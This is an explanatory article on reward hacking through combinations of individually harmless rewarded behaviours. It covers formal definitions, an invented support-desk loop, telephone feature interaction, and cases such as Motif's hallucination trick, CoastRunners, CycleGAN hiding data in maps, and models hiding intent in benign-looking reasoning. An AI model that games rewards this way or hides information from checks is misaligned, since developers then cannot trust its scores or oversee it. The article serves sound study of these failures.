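# How untested combinations of rewarded behaviours are exploited in AI training

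## Rewards with many parts, and what a combination exploit is

A combination exploit is a way of earning a high score in AI training by combining behaviours that look harmless individually. Developers who train an AI system by reward often score it on many behaviours at once. It is natural to check each behaviour separately, to see whether the system does it when it should and whether it is scored correctly. All of these checks can pass even when some combination of the behaviours earns a high total score and defeats the purpose of the training. This problem is a type of reward hacking. Telephone engineers have worked on a closely related problem since the late 1980s.

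### Reward, policy and proxy

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries things in an environment, receives a number, called the reward, for what it did, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. The rule or program that produces the reward is the reward function. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. It receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Where nobody can write the rule down, as with the quality of an essay, developers fit a reward function to examples or to people's preferences, and the result is called a reward model. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, which training adjusts to raise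 the reward.

The true reward is what the designers want. They usually have not written it down in full, so training uses a stand-in called the proxy. If the proxy for a clean house is the absence of visible clutter, a robot can score well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets, as Dharna and colleagues point out. Scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward is called reward hacking, or specification gaming.

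Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put this into mathematics. Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π collects on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the outcome worse. One such pair among the policies under consideration is enough to meet the definition, even if training would never move from one to the other.

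*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, relative to a base policy such as the way people typically drive. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. An optimised policy is reward hacking if it gets less true reward than the base policy. The proxy and the true reward may diverge without limit in situations and actions that the base policy rarely or never produces, including combinations of behaviours that no ordinary person would try.

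### How a reward comes to have many parts

Many-part rewards often come from rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to score an answer. Developers use rubrics where no program can verify the answer, as in medical advice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. Another source is reward shaping, in which developers add smaller rewards to a main one so that the agent learns faster or leans towards behaviour they like. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every added component gives the policy one more thing to exploit. A rule called the aggregation combines the separate scores into one reward, and for rubrics it is most often a weighted sum.

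A combination exploit is reward hacking that needs two or more ingredients, each harmless when tested alone. An ingredient may be a behaviour, a term of the reward or a feature of the environment. The order of the exploit is the smallest number of ingredients that must be present together for it to work. Software engineers describe a similar idea in terms that are easy to confuse with these. In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues subtract one from the number of features, so an interaction between two software features has order one. In *WIFI*, Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count the features and call the result the cardinality.

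### An invented example: the support desk

In this invented example, a company trains an agent to run a support desk. Each session allows 20 actions. The agent earns 1 point for opening a follow-up ticket, which is meant for a customer whose problem may return, and 2 points for closing any ticket. The designers allow at most 3 open follow-ups at once so that the agent cannot flood the desk. A genuine ticket takes 4 actions of work and 1 action to close. A follow-up needs no work, so the agent can close it immediately.

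The designers test the behaviours one by one. An agent that only opens follow-ups reaches the cap after 3 actions and earns 3 points. An agent that only handles genuine tickets finishes 4 in its 20 actions and earns 8 points. The designers intend a mix of 3 genuine tickets (15 actions, 6 points) and 3 follow-ups that stay open until the customer replies (3 actions, 3 points). This mix earns 9 points with 2 actions to spare, so the agent that does both parts of the job scores highest.

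The agent can score higher by repeatedly opening a new follow-up and closing it. Each round takes 2 actions and earns 3 points, so a session of 10 rounds earns 30 points without helping any customer.

| Policy | Points from opening | Points from closing | Total | Genuine tickets resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open follow-ups only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Close genuine tickets only | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
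| Intended mix | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Open-and-close loop | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The loop never exceeds the cap on open follow-ups, because it never has more than one open at a time. But closing a follow-up makes room for another, so the cap prevents excessive opening only if the agent never closes what it opened. The designers also could not have found an upper limit on the reward by adding their two separate test scores, which sum to 11, because the loop earns nearly three times that.

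The proxy is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because moving from the intended mix to the loop raises the score from 9 to 30 but lowers the number of resolved tickets from 3 to 0. The base-policy definition explains why the designers might have trusted the proxy anyway. Human staff do not open empty tickets in order to close them, so points and helped customers would correlate quite well in the company's records. The loop is an unintended dominant strategy, which is a policy that outscores every policy the designers had in mind and does so in a way they did not want.

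This exploit has order two if only behaviours are counted. It has order three if the tester also counts "follow-ups need no work before closing", a feature of the environment that could have been different. The order of an exploit therefore depends on which ingredients the tester chooses to list.

### Four ways in which harmless parts combine

The loop is one of at least four patterns, and distinguishing them matters because a fix for one may do nothing for another.

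In compensation, points from easy items make up for a missed important one. A weighted sum invites this. If the judge gives each criterion i a mark sᵢ of 0 or 1, and the criterion has weight wᵢ, the usual rubric reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

cut off below 0 and above 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, explains where the incentive comes from. Each criterion pays a fixed rate, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more than a reminder to drink enough water, yet the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have and the reminder costs it almost nothing. A policy that maximises the expected sum has no reason to prefer the hard item. The paper is careful to call this an argument about the objective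 and not a proof that training will end up there. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes the same complaint about weighted sums, which treat all gains as "mutually compensatory".

Rubrics also contain many easy items. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that most of the reward weight in its rubrics goes to things an answer should contain. Listing the facts and disclaimers that should appear is much easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated, misleading or subtly false.

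A cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues is a minimal case of compensation. The true values of a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. Each room's score has the right sign, but cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 while cleaning the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen had been worth 2, the same proxy would have been safe, because it would not have ranked any set of rooms above a more valuable one. The proxy therefore fails only when the undervalued room is worth more than the others combined, and checking one room at a time cannot show whether it is.

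A second pattern is the loop, in which the agent repeats rewarded steps that bring it back to where it started. The support desk is one example, and the well-known racing-game boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track is another. A fix for compensation can miss a loop, because a loop does not depend on one item standing in for another. Suppose the company wants to stop agents from neglecting half the job, so it multiplies the points for opening by the points for closing instead of adding them. An agent that does only one of the two now earns nothing. But the intended mix earns 3 × 6 = 18 while the loop earns 10 × 20 = 200, so the loop's lead has grown from about three to one to about eleven to one.

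A combination can also arise when training on one reward gives the agent a skill that defeats the check behind another. For example, one reward might favour explanations that readers find convincing, while another favours answers that a human reviewer approves as correct. The reviewer is also a reader, so an agent that has learned to convince readers can win approval for wrong answers. Penalties can have a similar effect. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites work in which heavy penalties on undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intent behind reasoning that looked benign, which weakens any check that relies on reading it. *Motif* (2023) uses "misalignment by composition" to describe a related result in the computer game NetHack, where an agent's play agreed with human intuition under a learned reward but could stop doing so when the researchers combined that reward with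 the game's own.

Finally, a reward can combine with a feature of the environment that nobody considered. The reward may have only one term, since the second part of the combination lies outside it. For example, an evolved electronic circuit that was supposed to generate its own oscillation instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. This pattern is hard to catch with any method that starts from a list of things to test, because nobody would have listed the nearby computers.

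The boundaries are not sharp. The support desk example is a loop, but it works only because the ticket system allows tickets to be closed when nobody has worked on them.

### How fast the combinations grow

Thirty scored behaviours is a realistic number, given rubrics with about 26 criteria per prompt. Thirty behaviours form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 triples. Apel and colleagues give a formula for software features that also applies here: n behaviours form 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more. For n = 30, that is 1,073,741,793 sets. At one minute per test, the pairs take a little over 7 hours, the triples not quite 3 days, and all the sets about 2,000 years. Each additional behaviour roughly doubles the total.

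The billion both understates and overstates the real difficulty. It treats a behaviour as present or absent, but a loop also depends on the order of the steps and on repetition, so there are more cases to try than there are sets. However, most sets will contain nothing of interest. Apel and colleagues expect far fewer actual interactions than possible ones, since otherwise nobody could build working systems out of features. Much of the later argument depends on how many actual interactions there are and how many features each involves, which has to be found empirically.

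### The same problem in telephone networks

Telephone companies ran into this problem long before anyone trained language models. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) recounts that after computer-controlled switches arrived in the 1960s, engineers thought of telephone software as a base service plus features such as call forwarding or voice mail. Different developers usually built these features and tested them in isolation. By the end of the 1980s, the industry had noticed that features that worked well alone could interfere with one another, and it named the problem feature interaction.

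*Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) describes two telephone services that can be exploited in combination. Call forwarding sends calls for one telephone on to another. Originating call screening blocks outgoing calls to chosen numbers, for example so that parents can restrict what their children dial. Each service works as intended, but a child can reach a blocked number by setting it as the forwarding target of the family's own telephone and then calling home. Screening allows the call because the home number is permitted, and forwarding then sends it to the blocked number.

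The obvious fix is to process the two services in the opposite order, but that causes another problem. Suppose a subscriber who has blocked long-distance calls forwards his calls to a friend's house in a neighbouring town while he stays there. If forwarding runs first, screening treats each incoming call as long-distance and blocks it. Bredereke traces the conflict to a shared concept, the person being called, which forwarding changes without notifying the services that rely on it.

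This example is close to AI training because the child has a reason to look for the trick, much as an optimiser moves towards any policy with a higher score. An ordinary subscriber might never find it. The telephone engineers did have an easier task in one respect. Apel and colleagues define an interaction as the violation of a specification, and parents who block a number have specified quite clearly what must not happen. In AI training the corresponding specification is the true reward, which usually exists only in part. A tester who happened to trigger the support-desk loop would see a high score and no error message. Zave adds that some feature interactions are helpful, and that the line between good and bad ones is often subjective.

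Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Feature interaction*, concluded from the combinatorial growth that neither manual inspection nor simple testing was tractable in general. Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in their review *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, grouped the alternatives engineers had tried into three classes. Avoidance means preventing undesired interactions from arising. Detection means finding ways to identify and locate interactions that are assumed to be present. Resolution means trying to limit the harm from interactions that are assumed to be present and detected. They judged every existing approach to be a partial solution. The subject has since spread well beyond telephony, and *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) extends it to systems composed of machine-learning models, where teams also build and test parts separately and discover unexpected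 behaviour when they combine them.

Proposals for AI training draw on all three classes and reflect four views. Supporters of systematic testing would list the behaviours and run a covering array, a planned set of tests in which every pair or every triple of behaviours occurs at least once. Others would search with an optimiser, training an agent purely for a high score and studying what it finds before the real training begins. A third group would change the aggregation so that fewer harmful combinations earn a high reward. A fourth group believes that some gaps will survive any preparation, so developers should audit rollouts, the agent's recorded attempts at its tasks, during training.

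## Recorded cases and what combined in each

Several research teams have described combination exploits in enough detail to identify what combined. Many of these accounts appear in the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues. The scientists involved supplied 16 of its 26 stories first-hand, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. Dharna and colleagues chose stories because they were surprising, and mostly left out tests that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour. The collection can show that an exploit happened but not how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing went wrong or an exploit went unnoticed.

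### Motif: hallucinating the goal

In NetHack, which dates from 1987, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues tried to give an agent some common sense about the game without writing rules by hand. The game displays short messages, for example when a door opens or a monster dies. The researchers showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress. They collected answers for about 500,000 pairs and trained a reward model on them. The agent then learned to play by maximising a weighted sum,

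r = α₁ · r_learned + α₂ · r_task,

where r_learned is the reward model's score for the current message, r_task is the reward that the environment gives for a particular task, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights.

The exploit appeared in a task where the agent must find the oracle, a character several levels down. The environment gives 50 points for reaching the oracle and nothing for getting closer. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the oracle, so it never received any points to learn from.

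An agent trained on the learned reward alone lived longer, killed more monsters and earned a higher score than an agent trained on the game's own score. The score-trained agent killed the pet that accompanies the player in 99% of games, because doing so earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills. The agent trained on the learned reward killed its pet in about 33% of games, although this figure varied widely.

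With the two rewards added together, the agent completed the oracle task about 30% of the time. (Dharna and colleagues give 40%, but the lower figure comes from the original paper.) No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. When the researchers looked at how the agent was playing, however, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

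1. Survive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the yellow mold and immediately eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. Monsters now look like other characters from the game.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without fighting back, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the monster happens to look like the oracle. The environment checks only what the neighbouring character looks like, so it declares the task complete.

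This exploit combines at least four things: the ability to survive, the reward for reaching the oracle, hallucination, and a check based on appearance. Survival skills are useful in any version of the game. Hallucination is an ordinary hazard for human players, and a check based on appearance works as long as the agent sees correctly.

The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", which implies that each reward leads to aligned behaviour on its own. That is truer of the learned reward than of the task reward, because the check was always flawed and the agent trained on the task reward alone was too unskilled to reach the flaw. That agent would have got the same result with a sound check, so an agent's failure at a task it cannot do is very little evidence that the reward for that task is safe.

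The published settings help explain why the agent took so much trouble. The task reward had a weight of 10, so reaching the oracle was worth 10 × 50 = 500. The learned reward had a weight of 0.1, so a message that the reward model rated one standard deviation above average was worth about 0.1 on its first appearance. One success was therefore worth about 5,000 such messages. The learned reward probably mattered because it kept the agent alive long enough to find the trick. It may also have encouraged the first steps directly, since the messages it rated highly included reports of killing monsters and offers to eat a corpse.

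The researchers had also changed the game so that the agent could eat the items it carried, which the standard interface mostly prevented. If the agent needed this change to eat the yellow mold, the change was a fifth factor in the combination.

#### The reworded prompt

The exploit depended on how the researchers worded their prompt to Llama 2. To test the method's sensitivity, they wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning. It referred to "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and mentioned improvement towards the goal. The agent trained with the resulting reward model learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

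The exploit was still possible after the rewording, because the faulty check was still in place. The rewording changed the language model's preferences and therefore the learned reward, which led training to a different solution. This would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts. Comparing them on maximising the game score would not have helped either, since the researchers found no significant difference in performance between the prompts on that task.

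#### The task without hallucinations

The researchers also repaired the check in a modified task called oracle-sober, where the agent succeeds only if it is standing by the oracle and not hallucinating. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards could still solve this version, although less often than the original. This suggests that adding the rewards was not enough to cause the problem, since the same sum could support the intended behaviour once the check was stricter. But the repair was specific to one exploit, and the researchers knew which condition to add because they had already seen the agent use that exploit.

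The same project had a smaller problem on the game-score task. The reward model encouraged the agent to interact with armour and weapons, but none of the agent's available actions let it do so, and it could get stuck trying endlessly. The researchers prevented this by dividing the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earned only one-eighth as much. This fix was more general because it limits any loop that relies on repeating the same message, whatever the cause. It did not stop the hallucination trick, which needs to succeed only once.

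### Rewards that never run out: CoastRunners and Pokémon

The circling racing boat mentioned earlier comes from CoastRunners, a game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for progress around the track. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent's average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

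This case combined points for hitting targets, targets that reappear, and a lagoon that contained them. The points would draw a boat along the track if each target gave them only once. Reappearing targets do little harm if a boat has to complete a lap to reach them again, and a lagoon without them is only a place to turn around. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon.

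OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and adding a small amount of human feedback, but did not report a fix. DeepMind (2020) later diagnosed the problem as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best because it was not potential-based. A potential-based reward gives the agent points for moving to a better position and takes the same points away when it retreats, so circling earns nothing overall. The term "shaping reward" is slightly misleading here, since the points were the game's own score and not a bonus the researchers had added. The diagnosis still fits, and agents learning to ride a bicycle or play football have become stuck in similar loops, as have StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recharge in order to damage them again.

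A Pokémon agent got stuck for a related reason. Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, wanted an agent to explore *Pokémon Red*. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had already seen. At each step, it compared the current screen with these copies, and if none matched within a set threshold, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. This worked well at first, and the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room and go outdoors.

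Once outside, the agent stayed in one part of the starting town, where flowers, moving water and people walking about kept producing screens that did not match any stored screen. Even ten objects that each switch independently between two appearances can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different screens, so the agent could collect novelty rewards for a long time without leaving that area.

Dharna and colleagues attribute the exploit to three factors: a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that observes individual pixels. The novelty reward had caused no trouble in the starting room. Animation is harmless when the reward ignores novelty, and pixels are a common form of input for game-playing agents. If the system had recorded only that flowers were present, their movement would not have counted as new. Whidden used a simpler fix, raising the threshold so that small changes no longer earned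 a reward, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues warn that a more abstract description of the screen might not solve the problem, because an agent could look for new ways to trigger novelty in that description.

### Networks that help each other: CycleGAN and PAIRED

CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style into another, is not reinforcement learning. Its training minimises penalties, called losses, instead of maximising a reward, but two harmless-looking objectives can combine in the same way. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. The realism loss penalises outputs that a separate network, trained to spot fakes, can distinguish from genuine maps or photographs.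 The cycle loss penalises differences between an original image and the result of translating it to the other style and back. For a photograph x, this loss is the size of the difference between G(F(x)) and x.

Neither loss alone requires the networks to hide information. F could satisfy the realism loss by drawing a convincing map of anywhere, or the cycle loss by copying the photograph. Together, the losses require a plain map from which G can recover every rooftop and tree, although a genuine map leaves out most of that detail. The networks satisfied both losses by hiding the missing detail in a faint, fine-grained pattern in the map.

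Chu and colleagues noticed the hidden information because the restored photographs showed details that were not visible in the maps. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that area of the map looked solid grey. When the researchers increased the contrast, they saw variation in areas that had looked blank. They then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, while noise that varied slowly across the image had little effect. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. These tests indicate that most of the information was in the fine pattern and not in the visible map.

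The trick defeats the purpose of the cycle loss, which was to make the networks learn meaningful correspondences between maps and photographs. It also creates a security weakness, because an attacker can make G produce almost any chosen photograph by adding an invisible pattern to a map. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a channel to the map where the networks could store the extra information openly, but left testing it for future work.

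PAIRED involves cooperation between agents. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to generate training environments automatically. If a program earns its reward by making an agent fail, it tends to build impossible environments. PAIRED therefore trains three components: an adversary that builds the environment, a protagonist that the researchers want to improve, and an antagonist that attempts the same tasks. The reward depends on

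regret = (antagonist's score) − (protagonist's score).

The adversary and the antagonist both try to increase this number, and the protagonist tries to reduce it. An impossible environment gives the antagonist and the protagonist the same low score, so the adversary gets no reward. The adversary does best by building an environment that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot yet.

On a difficult hand-made maze that the agents had not seen before, protagonists trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that only tried to make them fail and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In PAIRED, the adversary finished building each maze before the two agents entered it, so both faced the same test.

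Dharna and colleagues describe a less successful attempt in a simulated robotics task, where the adversary could change the resistance of a joint while an agent was moving. The adversary appeared to identify which agent it was facing, then made the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. This increased the regret without teaching the protagonist anything useful. The shared reward had been harmless in the mazes, and an adversary that acts during an attempt is harmless if it treats both agents alike. The exploit required both, plus a way to tell the agents apart.

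The researchers never established exactly how the adversary did this. Once the agents had begun to move differently, it may have recognised them from their positions, and the antagonist may have learned to return to positions that identified it. The account does not mention a fix. However, Dennis and colleagues also reported good results from the same combination with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied forces to the robot's joints at every time step.

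### Tax avoidance in the AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) simulated an economy in which agents gather materials, trade and build houses while a planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets their taxes. The agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods. The researchers describe taxation as a form of reward shaping, which makes this a useful comparison with the other cases.

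In an invented example of such a strategy, an agent pays 40% tax on the first 10 coins it earns in each period and 10% on anything above that. If it earns 10 coins in each of two periods, it pays 4 + 4 = 8 coins in tax. If it earns all 20 in one period, it pays 4 + 1 = 5 coins. The saving requires both separate periods and unequal rates, because the agent could not shift income within a single period, and shifting it would not change the tax if every coin were taxed at the same rate.

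Zheng and colleagues did not ban the strategy. Their planner learned alongside the agents, so it could adjust taxes in response to what they did. They report that the resulting taxes performed well despite the avoidance, improving the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with the Saez framework, a standard approach from tax theory. A follow-up paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports gains of more than 12% over the same framework in simulations with four agents and 8.6% with ten, measured as equality multiplied by productivity.

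These figures compare complete tax systems, so they do not isolate the cost of the avoidance. It is therefore unclear whether this case counts as reward hacking, especially since the agents were supposed to pursue their own interests.

### Which kinds of combination the cases represent

| Case | Ingredients | Kind of combination | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Survival skills, payment for the oracle, hallucination, check based on appearance | A learned skill defeats a check, with help from an overlooked feature | Stricter check |
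| CoastRunners | Points for targets, targets that reappear, lagoon | Loop | No fix reported |
| Pokémon | Novelty reward, animation, pixel input | Overlooked feature of the environment | Higher novelty threshold |
| CycleGAN | Realism loss, cycle loss, maps that hold less detail than photographs | A learned skill defeats a check | Extra channel proposed but not tested |
| PAIRED | Shared reward, adversary that acts during the attempt, agents that it can tell apart | A learned skill defeats a check | No fix reported |
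| AI Economist | Unequal tax rates, separate tax periods | Unclear, since no one measured the harm | Planner that learns alongside the agents |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Pokémon agent was also in a loop of sorts, because it kept collecting rewards in the same place, and the CoastRunners loop depended on a feature of the map that the researchers had not considered. In Motif, CoastRunners and Pokémon, the reward did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by looking at what the agent was doing, and the two successful repairs came after that.

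None of the six is a clear case of compensation, perhaps because people choose to retell memorable cases. A burning boat that drives in circles is easy to remember, but an answer that skips the hardest item on its rubric may just look like a poor answer. The evidence for compensation comes mainly from studies that score many answers against rubrics, where researchers can detect a pattern that would not stand out in any single answer.

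## Why correct scores for single behaviours do not settle combinations

Scoring each behaviour more carefully before training helps prevent exploits like these, but it leaves two problems. If the scores are slightly out of proportion to one another, adding them up can rank some combinations in the wrong order. Even if every score is exactly right, a combination may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

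### The cleaning robot in full

Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, not counting ties. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are considered.

Their cleaning robot decides whether to clean each of three rooms, so it has 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. With rewards listed in the order [attic, bedroom, kitchen], the true reward in this example is [1, 1, 1].

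If the designers ask only for the attic and bedroom, the proxy is [1, 1, 0], and the pair is unhackable. To increase the proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more of the two listed rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. Neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward never falls.

If the designers ask only for the attic to be cleaned, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], and the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. Cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. Their true rewards are 1 and 2, so the true reward ranks them in the opposite order.

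The same method applies to the earlier example, where the proxy is [1, 1, 1] and the true reward is either [1, 1.5, 2] or [1, 1.5, 3].

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True reward, kitchen worth 2 | True reward, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
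| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With the kitchen worth 2, cleaning any two rooms is better than cleaning any one, so no pair of sets reverses order. With the kitchen worth 3, the only reversal is the one already described, between the kitchen alone and the other two rooms. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term misweighting for proxies like [1, 1, 1], which include the right aims but get their relative importance wrong.

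Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers can leave details out as long as the omitted details together do not matter more than any single detail they keep. The proxy [1, 1, 0] meets this condition because the omitted kitchen is worth 1, the same as each remaining room. The proxy [1, 0, 0] fails because the two omitted rooms are worth 2 together, more than the one remaining room, which is worth 1.

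This rule of thumb catches some bad proxies but not all. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. The proxy gives 1.5 for cleaning the bedroom and 1 for cleaning the attic and kitchen, but the true rewards are 1.5 and 1.8. The proxy and the true reward rank the two options in opposite orders, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. This happens because the kitchen, although worth less than either of the other rooms, is worth more than the 0.5 difference between them.

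In their appendix, Skalse and colleagues say they found no simple rule for which omissions are safe, and that designers seem to have to make sure that no two sets of rooms swap places in the ranking. Three rooms give 8 sets and 28 pairs of sets, while thirty rooms give over 500 quadrillion pairs.

### Why chance makes almost every proxy hackable

The safe proxies above stop being safe if the robot can act at random. With the earlier true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and a true reward of 1. A robot that tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the kitchen policy to the coin policy therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Without randomness, any gain on the proxy was at least 1, which was enough to make up for a neglected kitchen, but with randomness the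 gain can be arbitrarily small.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions by chance), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. A constant reward is safe but gives the agent nothing to learn from. A reward with an identical ranking can look different from the true one, as with the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier, but it does not simplify what the designers want.

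The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits usually counting for less. The value of a policy π under a reward R is

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

A policy's total reward is found by multiplying each reward by its visit count and adding the results. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each visit to x and 1 for each visit to y, while the true reward gives 1 and 2. A policy that makes 3 more visits to x and 2 fewer to y gains 1 on the proxy (3 − 2) but loses 1 in true reward (3 − 4). Dividing these changes by a thousand makes the gain and loss smaller but leaves their signs unchanged. As long as the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, some adjustment will raise the proxy and lower the true reward, unless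 the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same total.

Ruling out bad policies does not help much. Designers might consider only policies with close to the highest possible reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still allow small changes in every direction, so the theorem applies to them too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result differently, by looking for small changes to a policy that raise one value and lower the other. Its proof also covers agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

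### What changes when there are finitely many policies

With a finite list of policies, the agent can no longer make arbitrarily small adjustments, and useful unhackable proxies exist again. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward towards its opposite and stopping at the first new tie between two policies. Policies must tie before they can swap places, so the resulting reward differs from the true one but reverses none of its rankings. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite list, which is why the cleaning robot had safe proxies before it could choose by tossing a coin.

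*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in order along the line, rank them in reverse, or score them all equally, so a partial tie is impossible.

The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the designers' proxy is safe. It also does not guarantee much simplification. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two situations and two actions, in which any reward that gives three of the four deterministic policies the same value also gives the fourth that value.

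Another option is to consider very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is useful for the policy where training should end up, but it does not cover the other policies the agent might pass through or settle on.

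### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the policies. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a very high true reward, not only the reverse. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which designers don't need to worry about.

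*Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and defines hacking relative to a base policy instead. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below a chosen size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the size threshold to agents that plan with an inaccurate model, and finds that it allows guarantees. With rewards between 0 and 1, its simpler bound limits reversals to about 100 times the model's error when the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, and to about 10,000 times at 100 steps. These guarantees cover errors in the model, so they do not show how far a flawed reward can be trusted.

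### When the value of a pair is not the sum of its parts

For the cleaning robot, a clean kitchen is worth the same whether or not the attic is clean, so exact scores for the three rooms would give exact scores for every combination. But many behaviours affect one another's value, and then exact scores for each one are not enough to score their combinations.

Let S be the set of behaviours that an agent shows. The simplest model that allows for interactions gives S the true value

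V(S) = (sum of aᵢ for each behaviour i in S) + (sum of bᵢⱼ for each pair i, j in S).

Here aᵢ is the value of behaviour i alone, and bᵢⱼ is the extra value or harm when i and j occur together. A test of behaviour 1 alone measures V({1}) = a₁. No pair is present, so no b appears in the result. This is true of every single-behaviour test, which means that the results are compatible with any values of the pair effects whatsoever. To find b₁₂, a tester has to observe both behaviours together and calculate

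b₁₂ = V({1, 2}) − V({1}) − V({2}).

Suppose the support-desk agent from the earlier example can also change the email address on an account when someone asks, which saves customers time and is worth 3. It can also send a password-reset link to the address on the account, which is worth 2. If it does both, a stranger can take over an account by asking it to change the address and then send a reset link. If the pair effect is −25, the joint value is 3 + 2 − 25 = −20.

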